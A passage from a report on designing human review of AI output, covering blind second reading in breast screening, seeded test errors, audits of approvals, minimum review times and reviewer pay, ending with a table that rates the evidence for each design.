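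In the experiment, the correction rate was 19.1 percent when second readers knew whether a person or an AI had made the first marks, and 13.6 percent when they didn't. Radiologists were also about twice as likely to overturn an AI's mistake as a person's, mainly because they removed the AI's false alarms, some of which may have been easy to spot. One of the researchers works for the AI's manufacturer. The result suggests that an organisation should hide the earlier verdict but still tell reviewers when an AI wrote the work.

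An AI can also be the blind reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study by Dembrower and colleagues, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement worked better than two radiologists alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as the usual two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95 percent interval 1.00 to 1.09). The review advises against averaging this result with that of the Swedish risk-score trial, because the two studies were designed to answer different questions.

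Blind review by a second person roughly doubles the reviewing time, and settling disagreements adds more. Many organisations would have time for it only on high-stakes items and a random sample of the rest. If both reviewers use the same AI assistant, they may also miss the same faults. Reviewers may take less care when they know someone else will check their work, so it could help not to tell them which items will get a second review.

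### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded errors to test X-ray screeners. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should flag it, and then sees a message saying it was a test. Screeners get practice with rare threats and learn about their own misses, and managers can measure performance without waiting for a real bomb.

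The method also works well for other kinds of review. In an experiment at a machine-learning conference that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was similarly informative.

At airports, a screener's alarms on ordinary bags give a good estimate of false rejections, because nearly all of those bags are harmless. Someone reviewing AI output may be right to reject an ordinary item, so to estimate false rejections the organisation also has to include items that it has carefully confirmed are sound.

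Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes a long time if seeded faults are kept rare. A reviewer who handles 20 items a day, one in 100 of them seeded, would need 250 working days to see 50 seeded faults. If the reviewer caught 80 percent of those, the margin of error would still be about 11 percentage points. A whole team's detection rate can be measured much sooner.

The test also fails if reviewers can easily recognise the seeded faults as fakes. If the AI assistant flags every fault, a high score shows only that reviewers read its warnings, so some of the faults should be ones the assistant has missed. The software must automatically block seeded items after approval so that a deliberate fault never reaches a customer.

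### Auditing approvals as well as rejections

In an audit, someone re-examines a random sample of finished cases, ideally without knowing the outcome. The sample has to include approvals, because hardly anyone complains about an undeserved approval. If managers look only at disputed rejections, reviewers may learn that approving is safer.

The follow-up in the Swedish trial in effect audited every clear result, which was possible because missed cancers usually come to light. For most AI output, the auditor has to look for the fault, and needs more time and different tools than the reviewer had.

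Small audits of approvals can be falsely reassuring. The careful reviewer in the opening example approved 922 items, 10 of them faulty. A random sample of 100 approvals would have about a one in three chance of missing all 10. Auditors can find more mistakes by focusing on the fastest approvals or the most serious items, but they still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

Audits are a sound way to measure mistakes, but there is much less evidence that they make reviewers more careful. They also come too late to correct irreversible decisions.

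### Minimum time per case

Software can block approval until a set number of minutes has passed. This prevents the most obvious rubber-stamping, such as approving a long document in two seconds, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the document.

A minimum review time also has to fit the workload. A reviewer with 480 minutes a day can review at most 48 items at 10 minutes each. If the organisation keeps sending 80 a day, it has to hire more reviewers, let 32 items wait or accept that nobody will check them. A cap on daily cases forces the same choice, but it lets the reviewer spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones.

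The evidence for fixed minimum review times is indirect. The extra examiner hours in 2010 seem to have improved decisions on drug patents, but examiners could divide those hours as they liked. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that a longer review may help little if the reviewer begins with the AI's answer.

Spreading time evenly may also be a poor use of it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. These findings reflect the experts' impressions rather than how many errors they caught, and they might have felt differently with more time.

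### Separating pay from throughput

An organisation can avoid the incentive that patent examiners' credits create by paying reviewers for their time rather than for the number of items they finish or approve. Reviewers usually finish fewer cases under this arrangement, and some may work slowly without becoming more accurate.

There is no good direct test of whether changing how reviewers are paid improves AI-assisted review. The US patent office's small bonuses for prompt work caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so rewards for speed aren't always harmful. When Google DeepMind offered fact-checkers a bonus for accuracy, they relied on wrong AI advice just as much as without one. Changing the pay scheme removes a reason to rush, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise faults.

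Rewarding quality is also difficult. ICML gave its top reviewers awards and free registration, and those reviewers were more likely to say that they checked a language model's output extremely carefully, but they may have been careful regardless of the rewards. Area chairs also gave higher ratings to longer reviews, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. A language model can lengthen a review with almost no effort from the reviewer, so a bonus based on such ratings could reward padding.

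Audits and seeded errors are a better basis for rewards, as long as they also count wrongly rejected work. A fixed salary gives reviewers little protection from pressure if promotion still depends on the number of cases they close.

### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Anchoring and over-reliance | Moderate. Several experiments support it, but it gave doctors no clear gain in accuracy and late AI access worked badly in a rushed writing task. |
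| Rules on what reviewers may ask an AI to do | Handing judgement to the AI | Weak. The ICML experiment was large, but many reviewers broke the rules. |
| One or two readers depending on an AI risk score | Spending scarce reviewers on easy cases | Strong in breast screening, but unknown for AI-written work. |
| Blind second review | Faults that one reviewer misses, and deference to an earlier verdict | Moderate in breast screening, with little direct comparison of blind and open review by people. |
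| Seeded errors | Rubber-stamping that approval rates hide | Strong as a measurement, less certain as a way to improve attention. |
| Audits of approvals and rejections | False acceptances that nobody reports | Strong as a measurement if the auditor can establish the truth, weak as a way to change behaviour. |
| Minimum time per case | Approvals too fast for a real review | Weak for fixed minimums, moderate for larger time budgets. |
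| Pay separate from throughput | Choosing whichever decision closes the case fastest | Weak, and mostly inferred from how patent examiners respond to credits and deadlines. |
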